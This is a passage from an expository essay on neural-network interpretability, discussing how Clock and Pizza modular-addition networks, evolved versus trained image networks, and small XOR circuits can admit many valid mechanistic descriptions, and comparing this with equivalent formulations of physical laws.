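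The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because the halfway point is then the centre and could belong to any line. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar trouble. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right and the Clock network got them all right.

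The two full networks therefore behaved differently, even though they gave the same answers. The Pizza network's score for the right answer fell as the two numbers approached opposite sides of a circle. After the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. So finer measurements of the output can reveal a difference in method that does not show in the answers.

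Here the architecture acted as an inductive bias on the network's method as well as its answers. Small changes to other settings or to the random starting weights could also produce a different method, or several working in parallel. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) says the wave patterns emerge through a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which the random starting weights favour some patterns over others. Clock and Pizza still have much in common, since both represent numbers as points on circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single, more abstract algorithm covers such networks. Whether two networks use the same method can therefore depend on how detailed the description is.

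### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example. It studies networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour, so a single picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people chose images they liked and a program bred new ones from them. The researchers then trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull.

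Kumar and colleagues could also draw the activity of every unit inside each network as a picture. The evolved network had an orderly structure, with separate parts for separate features. The trained network split single features into unconnected pieces, and changes to one feature disturbed others. They call this a "fractured entangled representation".

Two formulas can agree on every input and still respond differently when altered. The functions x² and max(0, x)² + max(0, −x)² are equal for every x, and both give 9 at x = 3 and x = −3. Doubling x² gives 18 at both points, but doubling only the first term of the longer formula gives 18 at 3 and 9 at −3. Symbolic regression on the outputs would return x² for both, which is correct but doesn't show how either calculation is organised. The difference appears only when someone alters the calculation or trains it further. *Towards Error-Centric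 Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can agree on everything observed and disagree under intervention.

The evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture, and it is only a hypothesis that large models have the same problem. But the example establishes that two networks can produce identical outputs for every input and still work differently inside.

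### Many readings of one small network

In these examples, researchers could still describe each network's method by looking inside it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests leave only one description standing. They used networks small enough to check every candidate, starting with one that computes XOR. This function of two inputs, A and B, gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Several formulas produce it, including these two:

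- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers searched for descriptions in two ways. In one, they deleted parts of the network, kept every circuit that still computed XOR, and looked for logical operations that each unit could be performing. They found 85 circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

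A unit can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activity levels count as "true". If a unit adds two binary inputs, A and B, its activity is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four input pairs. The unit computes "A or B" if 1 and 2 both count as true, and "A and B" if only 2 does.

The other search started from a formula and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. It used a stricter test called an interchange intervention. In the first formula above, for example, the intermediate value "A and B" is 0 for the inputs (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The researcher runs the network on (1, 0) but copies in the activity that supposedly holds "A and B" from the run on (1, 1). According to the formula, the output should change from 1 to 0. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate formulas for XOR and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed every such test,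 including at least one for each formula.

Larger networks had even more descriptions. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number grew from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of a formula, and none had only one interpreted circuit.

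These counts exaggerate the number of rival theories, because the researchers treat the same formula in different units as an incompatible explanation. Only 56 formulas for XOR fit a network of this depth. But two different formulas passed the same intervention tests, which is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network contains an implicit explanation for researchers to extract. The tests may not be strict enough to identify that explanation.

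XOR also has only four possible inputs, so few cases can rule out a wrong description. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of valid descriptions fell as the number of functions rose from one to four. A law of motion applies to far more cases, so it should rule out more descriptions, but how many would remain is unknown. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

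### A translation that fits anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more sweeping result. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers translate the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. They can do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates and assigns some of these to each variable. They swap coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activity and let the network finish. The theorem states that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any network can pass these tests for any algorithm that solves the same task. It has five assumptions:

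- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- Every layer has different activity for different inputs.
- From every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

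The falling ball shows how the proof works. Suppose a network predicts the ball's next position to the nearest metre, and someone claims that it first calculates the ball's average speed over the last second. For positions of 20 and 45 metres, this speed is 25 metres per second. For positions of −20 and −15 metres, it is 5. If a researcher copies the 5 from the second run into the first, the claimed algorithm predicts 45 + 5 + 10 = 60 metres.

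The network can pass this test without calculating a speed. Its activity differs for every input, so it can serve as a label for the input. The map turns each label into a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input, and a list then gives the speed for that input. Swapping coordinates produces a mixed code that belongs to no real input. The map can send this code to any unused pattern of activity, including one from which the network outputs 60. Infinitely many such patterns exist, so the map can do the same for every possible swap. The map is then a giant lookup table, and it contains the algorithm that the researcher claims to have found in the network.

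Sutter and colleagues also fitted such maps to Pythia, a family of small language models. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible maps, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task at all. So flexible maps can succeed even when the theorem's last assumption doesn't hold.

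But the maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the sentences used to fit them. The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that a map fitted to some cases will work for others. Not every algorithm matched in practice either. In a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, an algorithm that copied the first input scored only about 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small.

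### Ruling out readings

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. These can only rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates, so they are much less able to act as lookup tables. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But networks don't store everything linearly. On the clock's circle, a linear map can read a number's cosine and sine but not the number itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, which is the dilemma in their title.

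Requiring the map to work on new cases is a better rule because it doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store information. If a map works only on the cases used to fit it, its success is evidence about the person who fitted it rather than the network. The ball's step rule passed the same kind of test when it predicted throws that weren't used to fit it.

Another reply is to require that interventions on the network have the effects the description predicts. As with the XOR network, more than one description may pass this test, but it can exclude many. Kantamneni and colleagues first applied it to networks that learn y = w·x from examples. Suppose a network is given x = 2 with y = 6 and must find y for x = 5. It can calculate w = 6/2 = 3 and then 3·5 = 15. It can also calculate 5/2 = 2.5 and then 2.5·6 = 15, without finding w. When the researchers set the internal value of w to 0.5,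 the outputs changed as predicted in 4 of 25 networks, partly in 5 and not in the other 16. Even on such a simple task, a description that fits one network may not fit another.

The replies worked together in their experiment on springs, which combined linear maps with interventions and favoured the matrix exponential over two other numerical methods. For a spring without friction, the matrix exponential calculates the next position as

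x(next) = x·cos θ + (v/ω)·sin θ

where v is the velocity, ω the frequency in radians per second, and θ is ω times the time step. This is again a rotation, like the Clock's. If the spring starts from rest at x = 1, it is at −1 after half a cycle, and the formula gives exactly that. The Taylor expansion is one of the other two methods, and if it stops at the third power it gives 1 − π²/2, or about −3.9.

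The training data included time steps of up to a full cycle, so an accurate network could hardly rely on methods that work only for short steps. This agrees with the evidence from the network's activity. However, the experiment ranked only three candidates, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the networks might combine the best one with a method they didn't consider.

Some remaining differences are harmless. A description in feet is not a rival to the same description in metres, because one short conversion, the same for every input, turns one into the other. The same is true of a graph network's messages, which the data determine only up to a linear transformation.

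### What a built-in structure settles

A designer who builds physics into a network might reduce the number of valid readings, or might only choose one of them in advance. The graph networks of Cranmer and colleagues are partly an example of each.

Limiting message length reduced the number of possible readings, because if a network predicted perfectly, its short messages could contain only the forces. Merely calling the messages forces would not have reduced the readings. Anyone could have called the standard network's longer messages forces too, but the tests did not support that.

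The designers decided in advance, however, that the network would describe motion in terms of pairs and their effects on each other. They also chose whether to use forces or energies, and the network learned from the data how these vary with distance. Seabourne and Cicirello's proof that inertia, potential energy and friction are unique has the same limit, since it compares only networks that already divide the motion into those parts.

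The structure also does not determine how each part works internally. The results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that many different circuits inside the edge function could account for the same message. This hardly matters to someone who wants the force law, because the law depends on which message the edge function computes, not on how its units compute it.

### Forces and energies

Physics has several formulations of the same laws too. For a mass of 1 on a spring, Newton's version might be

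a = −6x

Hamilton's version starts from the energy p²/2 + 3x², and Lagrange's from v²/2 − 3x². All three predict the same motion. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations as theories that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and suggest that the same may be true of explanations of networks.

Physicists still hold that springs obey a particular law, because a short rule converts one description of a spring into another. The force is minus the slope of the potential energy, so a potential energy of 3x² gives a force of −6x at every position. A short conversion that works everywhere is a good reason to treat two descriptions as versions of one theory. The maps in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues don't provide that reason, because they are lookup tables with a separate entry for each case.

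The equivalence in physics has limits. Friction is a force with no corresponding potential energy, so two formulations that are equivalent for a frictionless spring can lead to different next steps when someone adds friction.

There may be no fact about whether a spring uses forces or energies, but the Hamiltonian network of Greydanus and colleagues does use an energy. A network can thus have one correct description of its calculation even though people can state the law it computes in several equivalent ways. Which description someone needs depends on their purpose, as Méloux and colleagues suggest in discussing whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to add two numbers doesn't need to know whether a network uses Clock or Pizza, but someone predicting which sums it will get wrong after losing some of its circles does.
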